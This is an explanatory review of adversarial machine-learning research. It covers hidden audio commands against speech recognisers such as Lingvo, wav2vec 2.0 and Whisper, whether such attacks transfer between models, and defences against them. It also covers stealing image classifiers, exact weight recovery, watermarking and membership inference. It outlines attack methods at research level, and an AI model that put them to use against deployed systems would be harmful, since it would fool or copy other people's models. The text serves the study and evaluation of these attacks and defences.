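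"Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition" tests its attack on Lingvo, a recogniser from Google, using 1,000 randomly chosen LibriSpeech clips. The target sentences were 1,000 other transcripts from the clean test set, each about as long as the original. Lingvo transcribed every altered clip as exactly the target sentence. It transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake, though its word error rate on them was just 4.47%.

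The listening study involved 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, three of whom failed simple check questions and were left out. Each worker did one of three 20-question experiments.

| Question | Unaltered clips | Qin and colleagues' attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (share answering yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of two clips is the original? (share choosing the unaltered clip over the attacked one) | – | 66% | 82% |
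| Are these two clips identical? (share answering yes when one was unaltered) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Listeners who heard both versions of a clip picked the original two-thirds of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time, so "imperceptible" is a little too strong. In a real attack, however, people usually hear only the attacked clip and would probably not notice anything.

### Simulated rooms

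Echoes can easily disrupt noise placed this carefully. Qin and colleagues passed their attacked clips through a simulator that adds a room's echoes, given its size, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long sound lingers. None of their clips worked afterwards, nor did any from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Qin and colleagues made the attack more robust to echoes by simulating rooms during the search for noise. At each step, they picked a random room, added its echoes to the attacked clip and adjusted the noise to lower the loss on the result. They first searched for noise that worked in a single room, then allowed somewhat louder noise and required it to work in several random rooms at once. They used 1,000 simulated rooms to build the attacks and 100 new ones to test them, with 100 LibriSpeech clips.

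In simulated rooms, the sturdier attack produced the exact sentence 63% of the time, or 65% with a slightly higher noise limit. Lingvo's WER on unaltered speech also rose to 15.42% in these rooms, and it transcribed only 31% of those sentences perfectly. Listeners heard noise in all of the sturdier attack's clips. By adding the masking penalty, Qin and colleagues could make 81% of these clips less noisy while keeping a success rate of about 50%. Listeners still heard noise in 83% of them, compared with 6% of unaltered clips. The attack could be hard to hear or work despite echoes, but it couldn't yet do both well. Qin and colleagues say it did not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

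### Seven recognisers on the same test set

Qin and colleagues attacked only one recogniser, as most studies did, so they couldn't tell whether a different design would resist better. Olivier and Raj (2022) ran the same attacks on seven recognisers, all trained on LibriSpeech. Two use LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes sound step by step, and two use transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. In each pair, one model is an encoder, which predicts text for each frame of audio, as DeepSpeech does. The other adds a decoder, which produces the text piece by piece, basing each piece partly on the ones before it.

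The remaining three are versions of wav2vec 2.0, a transformer that learns from speech without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining) before it learns to transcribe. The two smaller versions started from the same pretrained weights, but one was then trained to transcribe on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and the other on 960.

The table gives the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack, with three fixed target sentences, and of an untargeted "genetic" attack. The genetic attack, which uses no gradients, makes random changes to a population of altered clips and keeps the clips that raise the loss most.

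| Recogniser | Clean WER | Carlini–Wagner success rate | WER against the attacker's sentence | SNR of the Carlini–Wagner noise | WER under the genetic attack (about 20 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with decoder | 5.02% | 66% | 16.98% | 14 dB | 25.49% |
| LSTM encoder | 6.15% | 91% | 4.63% | 23 dB | 24.27% |
| Transformer with decoder | 4.11% | 100% | 0% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer encoder | 5.88% | 100% | 0% | 40 dB | 20.63% |
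| wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours | 6.27% | 100% | 0% | 35 dB | 13.19% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | 3.53% | 100% | 0% | 35 dB | 16.63% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 2.85% | 100% | 0% | 32 dB | 11.08% |

Both attacks take a lot of computing (5,000 steps per clip for Carlini and Wagner's, 2,000 for the genetic one), so Olivier and Raj ran them on only 100 clips. The 95% margin of error is about ±9 percentage points for the 66% success rate and ±6 for the 91%. Even if an attack succeeds on all 100 clips, its true success rate could be about 97%. The gap between the LSTM with a decoder and the transformers is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller differences in the last column could be.

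Olivier and Raj ran an untargeted version of PGD, the step-by-step gradient attack also used on images, on the whole clean test set. The transformers resisted PGD better than the LSTMs did, but Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the transformers more easily and with much less noise. Whether moving from LSTMs to transformers appears to improve security therefore depends on which attack a developer tests with. Olivier and Raj couldn't fully explain the reversal. For the models with decoders, they suspect that the extra depth keeps PGD from finding useful gradients, which would make those models look stronger than they are.

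Two attacks that had worked on other data had little effect on LibriSpeech. The genetic attack raised word error rate by only 7 to 20 points, even with noise at 20 dB. Its inventors had tested it on Speech Commands, where the choice was among ten single words. Olivier and Raj expected forcing a whole sentence to be much harder, so they tried only the untargeted version.

The other weak attack, Kenansville, removes the frequencies with the least energy, which recognisers often rely on but people hardly miss. At SNRs above 20 dB it barely raised WER, and below that listeners could easily hear the damage. The original study used a different distortion measure and dataset, and its published examples sounded worse than LibriSpeech's clean test set. Olivier and Raj suggest that the attack works best on speech that is already hard to recognise. If so, testing on the clean set, whose speakers an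 earlier recogniser handled well, understates how well the attack would work on ordinary recordings.

### Do attacks transfer between recognisers?

Attacks on images often transfer to models that the attacker has never seen, but researchers have disagreed about whether attacks on speech do too. Hadi Abdullah and colleagues tested this in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on speech systems. To give the attacker very favourable conditions, they trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, and picked 98 test clips that every copy transcribed correctly.

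They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make one copy output one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door". This gave 17,243 attacked clips, and none of them made another copy output the phrase or even include it among its ten most likely transcripts. Nothing transferred between copies trained with the same seed either, which they put down to tiny random differences in the graphics cards' arithmetic during training. PGD gave the same result on well over 200,000 more clips.

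There is less evidence than those numbers suggest, because the 17,243 clips come from at most 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase, and some are different stages of the same search. Still, the lack of any success across those combinations is a strong result for this model. Attacks transferred only with a much easier target, the model's own second choice of transcript, which might differ from the correct one by a word or two. With that target, 6.5% of the quieter attacks and 40% of the louder ones transferred.

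Chen, Zhang and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021). They argued that Abdullah and colleagues' noise was too closely fitted to one model, and that its traces of the target phrase were too weak for another model to detect. They also started from Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, but added random noise during the search and kept only frequencies from 200 to 4,000 Hz, so that the phrase had to survive these changes. Five of their ten phrases transferred to Microsoft's speech service, where 87 of the 92 attacked clips for "turn off the light" worked.

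Chen and colleagues hid their phrases in two-second clips of songs, while Abdullah and colleagues had to override clear speech. Chen and colleagues' SNRs ranged from about 4 to 12 dB, so the noise was at least a quarter as large as the song, far louder than in most LibriSpeech studies. They also counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared in any of the service's five most likely transcripts, or DeepSpeech's ten. Oddly, "turn off the light" never transferred to two newer versions of DeepSpeech. One possible explanation is that the added sound partly resembled a person saying the phrase, which would help with any good recogniser and depend little on how similar the models were. Chen and colleagues' study shows that attacks can transfer when the attacker can add a lot of noise, which doesn't contradict the finding that quiet attacks on speech fail to transfer.

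Olivier and Raj found an exception among models with shared pretraining. They built Carlini and Wagner's attack on the 960-hour version of wav2vec 2.0 and tried it on the 100-hour version. The WER against the attacker's sentence was 48%, so the second model output roughly half of the attacker's words. The WER was 61% in the other direction, and 86 to 108% between the LSTMs and transformers, which is practically no transfer. They called the wav2vec 2.0 attack the first targeted attack to transfer between recognisers, but most of its transferred outputs would fail an exact-match rule like the one Abdullah and colleagues used.

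The shared weights seem to matter most. Olivier and Raj also attacked the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model before it had learned to transcribe. They changed each recording to move the model's internal representation of it as far as possible from the original. At 30 dB, this attack raised WER from 3.5% to 49% on the 960-hour version and from 6.3% to 29% on the 100-hour version, both of which were built from that pretrained model. The attack had almost no effect on the large version, which was not built from that model, or on any of the LSTMs and transformers. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to a company's private recogniser if the company built it from a public model.

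Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested that situation with newer models, but on Common Voice recordings in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic rather than on LibriSpeech. They fine-tuned four public recognisers on each language, then attacked these private models using only the public originals. With SNRs of at least 27 dB, the average WER rose from 16.4 to 92.6%. They then trained the private models on examples that fooled the public ones, along with some built from both models' gradients, which reduced the WER under attack to 27.8%. An attacker who knew about the defence and trained a copy with the same method could still raise the WER to 37–49% in Polish and Portuguese.

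Attacks transfer less well between models that share no weights, but how much less depends on the models' design. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a program to produce noise against wav2vec 2.0, then tested it on HuBERT, another recogniser with self-supervised pretraining. On LibriSpeech at 20 dB, HuBERT's word error rate (WER) rose from about 2% to as much as 19%. OpenAI's Whisper had a WER of 4% without an attack, and four versions of the attack changed it by no more than about 1.5 points. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, and its decoder can use context to correct a damaged word.

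### Attacking speech as it happens

Xie and colleagues mainly aimed to attack speech recognisers while someone is still talking. Most attacks work on a finished recording, so they can't disrupt the transcription of live speech. Xie and colleagues' program transcribes the first second or so of a sentence, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts the next words. The program then uses the sound and the prediction to produce three seconds of noise for the speech that follows.

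The attack's highest word error rate (WER) was 35.6% at 20 dB, about three times that of an earlier live attack. That figure is for noise that starts immediately, but the program takes about 0.6 seconds to produce the noise. With a one-second delay, the highest WER in any setting was 19%. In one setting with a half-second delay, the attack did worse than a version without the language model.

The 35.6% is also higher than the 17% that PGD achieved, even though PGD had the whole recording and the correct transcript. With that information, a good enough search could have found any noise that Xie and colleagues' program produced. Their PGD search was therefore probably weak, and the comparison doesn't show that an attack works better when it predicts the words than when it knows them.

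### Whisper and defended recognisers

White-box attacks on Whisper succeed, but they can be extremely fragile. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 clips from LibriSpeech's clean test set, then changed how precisely the recogniser rounded numbers. With 32-bit numbers, one version of Whisper output the attacker's sentence every time. With a common 16-bit format, its output differed from the attacker's sentence for 72% of the clips, and the WER against the attacker's text was 79%. The change made almost no difference on unaltered speech. Since rounding alone can break an attack, it is less surprising that Abdullah and colleagues' attacks failed on separately trained copies.

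Pizarro and colleagues propose choosing the level of rounding at random as a defence. This only partly stops an attacker who doesn't expect it. Recognisers still output the attacker's exact sentence between about 34 and 88% of the time, depending on the recogniser and the attack. Even when they didn't, they may not have recovered what the speaker said. An attacker who knows about the defence can search for noise that works at every level of rounding. When Pizarro and colleagues tried this on German speech, the attack succeeded every time, with noise no louder than about 17 to 19 dB.

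Olivier and Raj's 2021 defence also relies on randomness. It adds random noise to several copies of the recording, cleans up the sound, transcribes each copy and combines the results. The same method works for image classifiers, where it picks the most common label. Voting on whole transcripts doesn't work for speech, because 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so Olivier and Raj used a program that lines up the transcripts and takes a vote on each word. On LibriSpeech, attackers who knew about the defence needed noise about ten times as large (a 20 dB lower SNR) to make the recogniser output even part of their chosen sentence.

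Recent tests of defended versions of Whisper show how much a result depends on the attack. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared six untargeted attacks on Whisper-small, using 999 clips from the clean test set. One was Muting Whisper, an earlier attack that puts the same short sound before every recording to make Whisper output nothing. Four defended versions had undergone different kinds of adversarial training.

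| Attack | WER of the ordinary model | WER after adversarial training (range over four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.70–5.86% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.13–9.80% |
| VMI-FGSM (a gradient attack designed to transfer) | 78.84% | 30.29–39.14% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 5.94–6.11% |
| Liao and colleagues' attack | 75.43% | 67.23–71.26% |

Muting Whisper was the strongest attack on the ordinary model and practically harmless to the defended ones. But Liao and colleagues built every attack against the ordinary model and then tried it on the others, so these results don't show that adversarial training solved the problem. An attacker with access to a defended model could look for a new sound that silences it.

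Liao and colleagues' own attack generates new speech instead of adding noise to the recording. A separate network turns the original speech into a description of its sounds, the attack changes that description by at most 10%, and another program, a vocoder, generates speech from the result. Without the part of the search that attacks Whisper, the WER was only 6.6%, so the vocoder isn't the cause of the errors. The attack also raised WER to 53% on the much larger Whisper-large, and to about 40% on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which differ from Whisper in both weights and design.

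The adversarial training had prepared the models for small additions to the sound wave, so it isn't surprising that a different kind of change fooled them. Comparing such an attack with the others is harder. SNR is a poor measure when the attacker replaces the whole sound wave, since new speech can sound the same and still differ in most samples. Liao and colleagues instead used programs that predict how good speech sounds to people. They ran each attack at the strongest settings they found that kept the speech above a minimum quality score.

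Liao and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to listen to the attacked clips. The volunteers judged 86% of the clips indistinguishable from the originals, and their transcripts had a word error rate (WER) of 5.47%. People could therefore still understand the words, which a limit on noise is meant to ensure. But ten listeners is a small sample, and two attacks that pass the same quality threshold may differ in how noticeable they are. The study did not test commercial services or recognisers that transcribe speech live, so its result may not apply to those systems.

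### Identifying speakers

Researchers also use LibriSpeech to attack speaker-identification systems, which process sound much as a recogniser does but output a probability for each known speaker instead of text. Researchers can therefore score an attack as they would on images, by how often the system names the wrong person, or the person the attacker wants to impersonate. Abdullah and colleagues distinguish identification from verification, where the system only checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be.

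LibriSpeech's readers recorded themselves at home or wherever they liked, so a classifier trained to identify them may partly learn to recognise their microphones and rooms. An attack that fools the classifier may therefore disguise the recording conditions more than the voice.

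## How are the theft of models and the leaking of training data tested?

To test whether an attacker can steal an image classifier, researchers usually train a victim model on CIFAR-10, send it query images and collect its answers. They train a surrogate model on those answers and compare the two models on CIFAR-10's test images. The score depends at least as much on the images the attacker starts with as on the attack. To test for leaks of training data, researchers train a model on a known part of a dataset and then try to tell, from the model alone, what was in that part.

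### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) links a surrogate model's accuracy and fidelity to different motives for theft. A thief who wants a working classifier without paying to develop one cares about accuracy. An attacker who wants to study the victim model, perhaps to build transfer attacks against it, needs high fidelity, which means the surrogate usually gives the same answers as the victim, even when the victim is wrong.

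Suppose a victim and two surrogates classify ten pictures. All three get the first seven right.

| Picture | Correct label | Victim | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | (various) | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| 8 | bird | bird | airplane | airplane |
| 9 | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| 10 | truck | automobile | automobile | truck |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 70% | 90% |
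| Fidelity | | | 90% | 70% |

Surrogate B is the better classifier, better even than the victim, but surrogate A is the better copy.

The two accuracies put limits on fidelity. If the victim's accuracy is a and the surrogate's is b, both are right on at least a + b − 1 of the pictures, and they must disagree on at least |a − b| of them:

a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

If a victim model has 95% accuracy and its surrogate has 93%, fidelity, the share of inputs on which they agree, can be anywhere from 88% to 98%. A paper that reports only accuracy therefore omits how closely the surrogate matches the victim, which matters for transfer attacks.

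Training on the victim's answers rarely gives a perfect copy, because training involves chance. Jagielski and colleagues measured this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They gave the surrogate the victim's training pictures, starting weights and order of training, so the only remaining differences were tiny random ones in the graphics card's arithmetic. Fidelity was only 93.7%, and it was 93.4% when the starting weights and order also differed. Fidelity on adversarial examples fell to between 65 and 74%.

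*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites the 93.4% as the maximum that such a copy reached. This isn't a general limit, since surrogates in the same 2019 paper reached 94.0% fidelity on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The Fashion-MNIST models were only about 90% accurate, and two models' predictions differ less often on easier or better-learned tasks.

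### Five ways to query a CIFAR-10 classifier

Studies of model theft on CIFAR-10 differ widely in where the attacker's query pictures come from. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim model's own 50,000 training pictures, without labels. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (Ahamed, Roy and colleagues, 2025) trained the victim on half of the training set and took the queries from the other half. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) used ImageNet pictures, and *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used Tiny ImageNet. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ran an attack that generates its own pictures.

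| Query pictures | Answers collected | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own training pictures | 4,000 | 95.75% | 93.29% | Jagielski and colleagues |
| Other half of the CIFAR-10 training set | 25,000 | 80.19% | 73.7% | Ahamed and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 94.6% | 88.2% | Atli and colleagues |
| ImageNet, with a victim of a different design | 100,000 | 84.5% | 61.4% | Atli and colleagues |
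| Generated pictures | 20 million | 94.91% | 87.36% | Cheng and colleagues |

(With Tiny ImageNet, Xu and colleagues got surrogates of 83 to 89% from victims of 90 to 91%.)

The surrogate in the table's third row probably did better than the one in the second because it started as a network already trained on ImageNet, while the other started with random weights. It would be odd if ImageNet pictures made better queries than CIFAR-10's own. When Ahamed and colleagues also started from pretrained networks, their surrogates improved markedly, especially with few queries. No two of these studies gave the attacker the same starting knowledge, so the attacks can't be ranked by their scores.

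The number of queries can also be misleading. Jagielski and colleagues compared two attackers who made the same number of queries. One trained only on the pictures that the victim model had labelled. The other also trained on the rest of the 50,000 pictures using MixMatch, which guesses labels for unlabelled pictures and trains on the guesses.

| Answers collected | Accuracy / fidelity, labelled pictures only | Accuracy / fidelity with MixMatch |
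|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% / 53.61% | 87.98% / 88.79% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% / 73.96% | 90.63% / 91.39% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% / 87.37% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

With MixMatch, an attacker got a better copy of the victim model from 250 of its answers than from 4,000 without MixMatch. But the attacker also had the other 49,750 pictures from the victim's training set, which don't count as queries. A person could label 250 CIFAR-10 pictures by hand in under an hour, so the victim's answers saved the attacker very little work.

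The half-and-half experiment supports the same conclusion. The victim was trained on 25,000 pictures with true labels and reached 80.19% accuracy. The surrogate had the same design but was trained on 25,000 similar pictures labeled by the victim, and it reached 73.7%. An attacker who paid someone to label the pictures would presumably have done about as well as the victim.

### Knockoff Nets, and whether the queries must resemble the victim's data

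In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) describe an attacker who copies an image classifier without knowing its training data, its design or what its labels mean. The attacker sends the classifier a large collection of unrelated photographs, receives a probability for each label, and trains a "knockoff" on the photographs and these probabilities. They report that this works even when the photographs come from a different source from the victim's training data and the knockoff has a different architecture, and that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

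Atli and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet pictures. In the original experiments, knockoffs of three victims (classifiers of everyday objects, bird species and eye disease) had kept 82 to 96% of the victim's accuracy. In the repeat, knockoffs of five victims kept 75 to 97%, confirming the basic result. Atli and colleagues then changed the conditions and found that the attack's success depended on several factors.

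Pretraining strongly affected the results. In the first tests, both the victim and the knockoff were adapted from networks trained on ImageNet, and the queries also came from ImageNet. When the victim was a nine-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the knockoff reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with the victim's 84.5%. A knockoff with another pretrained architecture reached 64.7%.

The choice of query pictures also affected the knockoffs' accuracy. With photographs of retinas as queries, knockoffs of the other four victims got only 3.9 to 41.9% of test pictures right. Even with ImageNet queries, the CIFAR-10 knockoff classified only 79% of horses correctly, compared with the victim's 96%, and 84% of deer, compared with 95%. The victim had labelled few of the ImageNet pictures as horses or deer, so the knockoff had few examples of either to learn from.

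The attack also did worse when the victim returned only its top label instead of all the probabilities. The knockoff's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0% for the bird classifier, which has 200 classes, and from 71.1% to 53.6% for CIFAR-10. Elsewhere, the same paper gives 88.2% instead of 71.1% for what seems to be the same attack, and it doesn't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues found a much smaller drop on CIFAR-10, of about 2 to 6 percentage points, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

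Atli and colleagues also built a filter to spot the attacker's queries. It recognised 96% of the ImageNet pictures sent to the CIFAR-10 victim and wrongly flagged 4% of real CIFAR-10 pictures. These figures may overstate how well such filters work, because CIFAR-10 pictures are blurry when enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels and the filter could have been detecting blur.

The best reply to this objection comes from the same paper, in which Atli and colleagues point out that a realistic attacker usually knows what a service is for and can collect suitable pictures from the web. Such an attacker gets a better copy of the model, and no filter can tell the attacker's queries from a customer's. They conclude that the threat is real, though for a different attacker from the one in *Knockoff Nets*. Later researchers have often tested this better-informed attacker while still calling the attack Knockoff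 Nets. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, runs Knockoff Nets with 60% of each dataset for training the victim, 20% for the attacker's queries and 20% for testing. The attacker's queries therefore come from the same dataset as the victim's training data, although Knockoff Nets was designed to work without such data.

### Stealing a model or paying for labels?

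It isn't clear what an attacker saves by stealing a model if the attack requires images like those the model was trained on. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that the victim model mostly serves to label the attacker's images, and that labels are often cheaper to get elsewhere.

By one estimate, commercial services would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for about $2,000 to $2,400, and the pictures themselves are free to collect. An attacker who needs 20 million generated queries to copy a model breaks even only if each answer costs less than about a hundredth of a cent. An attacker who already has 3,000 real CIFAR-10 pictures, which were found to be enough for a useful copy, needs far fewer queries and breaks even at 80 cents an answer.

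To find out how much unrelated queries contribute, Shafran and colleagues altered the victim models. An altered victim classifies pictures normally if they resemble its training data, but passes other pictures to a second model with unrelated decision boundaries. The attacker then learns nothing useful from unrelated queries, and their success depends on how much suitable data they have. ImageNet queries can work on ordinary victims because those victims don't pass unrelated pictures to a second model. But Shafran and colleagues found that even with ordinary victims, adding unrelated pictures to suitable ones made little difference.

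The argument is convincing for CIFAR-10, where a label costs about four cents because labelling the images takes no expertise. It is weaker for a classifier of medical scans, which need a specialist to label them. It also applies only to thieves who want an accurate model, since hired labellers can't reproduce the victim model's mistakes. Shafran and colleagues leave out fidelity attacks, which try to copy the victim's predictions, including its mistakes.

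### An ImageNet-scale victim

A victim's answers might be more useful for training than ordinary labels if the victim had learned from data that nobody else has. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a network with 193 million weights that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. It put the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 97.2% of the time. Acting as the attacker, they queried it with ImageNet's training pictures and trained a smaller network on the answers. For comparison, they trained the same smaller network on ImageNet's own labels.

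| Training data for the smaller network | Top-5 accuracy | Top-5 fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of ImageNet, own labels | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| 10% of ImageNet, victim's answers | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| All of ImageNet, own labels | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| All of ImageNet, victim's answers | 94.26% | 96.24% |

The victim's answers improved the surrogate's accuracy by only 1.3 points with about 130,000 queries and 0.6 points with 1.3 million, and the surrogate never matched the victim. The table also shows that a fidelity score needs a baseline, because two good classifiers agree on most pictures when both are right. A surrogate trained on the victim's answers had a fidelity of 96.24%, while a network that had never seen any of those answers scored 95.11%.

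### Generated queries

The attacker in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) has no images, so a second network, the generator, makes them from random numbers. They don't need to resemble real objects. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which the victim and the surrogate disagree, then trains the surrogate to match the victim on them, and repeats both steps many times.

Random images alone would be nearly useless for training a surrogate. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of falling in the region of realistic pictures for a CIFAR-10 model, so 20 million random queries would produce about two. Cheng and colleagues used a generator and trained a surrogate to 87.36% accuracy with 20 million queries, or 400 for every picture in CIFAR-10's training set. Accuracy varied with the surrogate's architecture, and one alternative reached only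 73.89%. On CIFAR-100, with ten times as many queries, the best surrogate reached 58.72%, compared with the victim's 76.71%.

*Black-Box Ripper* (2020) trains a generator on pictures from another dataset, then searches the generator's outputs for useful queries. In four CIFAR-10 settings, its surrogates scored between 69.9% and 79.0%, while those of Knockoff Nets scored between 36.4% and 74.5%. A generator seems to help most when the available pictures are poor queries.

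Defences against adversarial examples may make theft easier. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) attacked adversarially trained models on three image datasets and found that an attacker with few queries could make better surrogate copies of them than of ordinary models. The copies also inherited some of the robustness.

### Recovering the exact weights

An attacker can avoid the randomness of training by solving for the victim's weights directly. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the input moves along a straight line, the network's scores therefore change linearly, except for a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker can compute that unit's weights, up to a scale factor and a sign, from the change in slope at the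 bend. Further queries determine the sign, and the attacker can then find the second layer's weights by solving a set of linear equations.

An attacker can't recover the scale factor of a ReLU unit's weights, because doubling all the weights into the unit and halving those out of it leaves every output of the network unchanged. The goal is therefore a network that gives the same output for every input, whether or not its weights are identical.

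On CIFAR-10, the copies' predictions matched the victim's on every test picture when the victim had fewer than 200,000 weights, and on more than 99% for larger victims. Each CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, so a network with 200,000 weights has room for only about 64 hidden units, and a network of that size usually classifies only about half of the pictures correctly. For victims trained on MNIST, the attack needed about 150,000 queries to copy a network with 12,500 weights and 1.2 million to copy one with 100,000. Every adversarial example that the researchers built on a copy also fooled the victim, which seldom happens with copies made by training.

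The attack needs the victim model's raw scores to 64-bit precision, and it fails if the service rounds them or returns only a label. Deeper networks are harder to recover because the attacker can't tell at first which layer caused a bend, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) describes how researchers have extended the method since 2020 by first finding the size of each weight in a layer and then its sign. Faster ways of finding the signs have let researchers recover much larger networks, but still not the kinds that lead the CIFAR-10 leaderboards.

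### Copying speech models

Self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT turn a recording into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which developers use for transcription, speaker identification and other tasks. An attacker who copies such a model can use the copy for all of these tasks. In *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models*, from 2022, Tsu-Yuan Hsu, Chen-An Li and colleagues pretrained a small model on unlabelled speech. They then selected a small share of the clips, queried the victim model for their representations and trained the small model to match them. The copy was effective even though the attacker knew nothing about the victim model's architecture.

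Fidelity has no obvious definition here, because two models can represent a sound differently and be equally useful. Researchers instead test how well a copy performs on the later tasks. Using LibriSpeech for the queries also makes the attack easier than it would be against a company's private speech model, because the standard versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were pretrained on LibriSpeech's 960 hours. The attacker therefore has their exact training data, which was the easiest case in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

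### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Many defences try to recognise suspicious queries, which doesn't work if the attacker's pictures look like a customer's. Cheng and colleagues instead treat all queries alike, replacing the victim with three networks of different architectures and averaging their answers. During training, each network learns to match the victim's answers on ordinary pictures while hindering a simulated thief that receives cropped, tilted and recoloured versions of them.

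The defence was tested against two attacks that need no real pictures. One uses the victim model's probabilities, and the other uses only its top label. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of surrogate models with one architecture, a version of ResNet18. ACT is an earlier defence.

| Defence | Attack using probabilities (20 million queries) | Attack using labels only (8 million queries) |
|---|---|---|
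| None | 87.36% | 84.67% |
| Random changes to the probabilities | 84.28% | 84.02% |
| ACT | 46.57% | 73.93% |
| MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% |

The averaged model gets 95.46% of CIFAR-10 right, slightly more than the original's 94.91%, so the defence doesn't reduce accuracy for customers. The first column overstates the defence's strength, because an attacker who receives probabilities can ignore all but the highest and run the label-only attack. The relevant figure is therefore 71%. That is a real reduction from 87%, but a classifier with that score is still usable.

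Other defences accept that theft will happen and try to prove it afterwards. A watermark is a hidden habit, such as giving a particular wrong label to pictures made by joining two others together, which the owner hopes a surrogate will pick up from the victim's answers. The owner later sends such pictures to a suspect model and counts how often it gives the telltale label. Xu and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of pictures this takes:

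N = 2(Z_{α/2} + Z_β)² / d²

Here d is the share of marked pictures that trigger the watermark, α is the accepted risk of flagging a model that wasn't stolen, β is the risk of missing one that was, and the Z values come from the normal distribution. With α at one in 10,000 and β at one in 100, a watermark triggered by 10% of marked pictures needs 7,730 pictures. One triggered by 1% would need about 773,000.

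Attackers can weaken a watermark without knowing what it is, for example by averaging the victim's answers over several altered versions of each query. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of MEA-Defender, an earlier watermark, from 61.8% to 15.6%, while the surrogate lost only half a point of accuracy. Xu and colleagues add their watermark to the victim's answers without retraining the victim, partly by changing some labels at random, with a probability that depends on how much a query resembles the watermark. Their watermark worked at least 36.6% of the time under all ten attacks they tried, so by the formula about 580 pictures would be enough. The attack that lowered the success rate to 36.6% produced a surrogate with 78.74% accuracy. Another attack produced a surrogate with 85.81% accuracy, on which the watermark still worked 53.2% of the time.

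In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) aim to detect stolen models with a mathematical guarantee. They add random noise to the victim model's internal features, then measure how much information the noisy features share with a suspect model's features. If it exceeds a threshold, they conclude that the suspect is a copy. They prove that the chances of a false accusation and of a missed theft both shrink exponentially as the owner tests more inputs. The method is limited in practice because the owner needs the suspect's internal features, which a thief who offers the copy as an online service wouldn't provide, and because the threshold depends on how many queries the thief made.

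### Membership inference on random halves of CIFAR-10

The simplest membership test classifies an image as training data if the model's loss on it is low. This is often wrong because some images are harder to classify than others. A clear photograph of a ship has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and a strange photograph may have a high loss even if it was in the training data.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, from 2022, Nicholas Carlini, Steve Chien and colleagues judge each picture by its own standard. They trained 256 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training set, so that about half of the networks had trained on any given picture. For each picture, they recorded the probability p that each network gave to the correct label and converted it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve. This gives one curve for networks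 that trained on the picture and another for those that didn't. The attack then computes

Λ = (likelihood of the victim's φ under the "in" curve) / (likelihood under the "out" curve)

and guesses "member" if Λ is large. Suppose networks that haven't trained on an odd picture of a bird typically give "bird" a probability of 0.3, and those that have give it 0.95. If the victim's figure is 0.94, the bird was very probably in its training set. For the clear ship, where both figures might be 0.999, the attack can say almost nothing.

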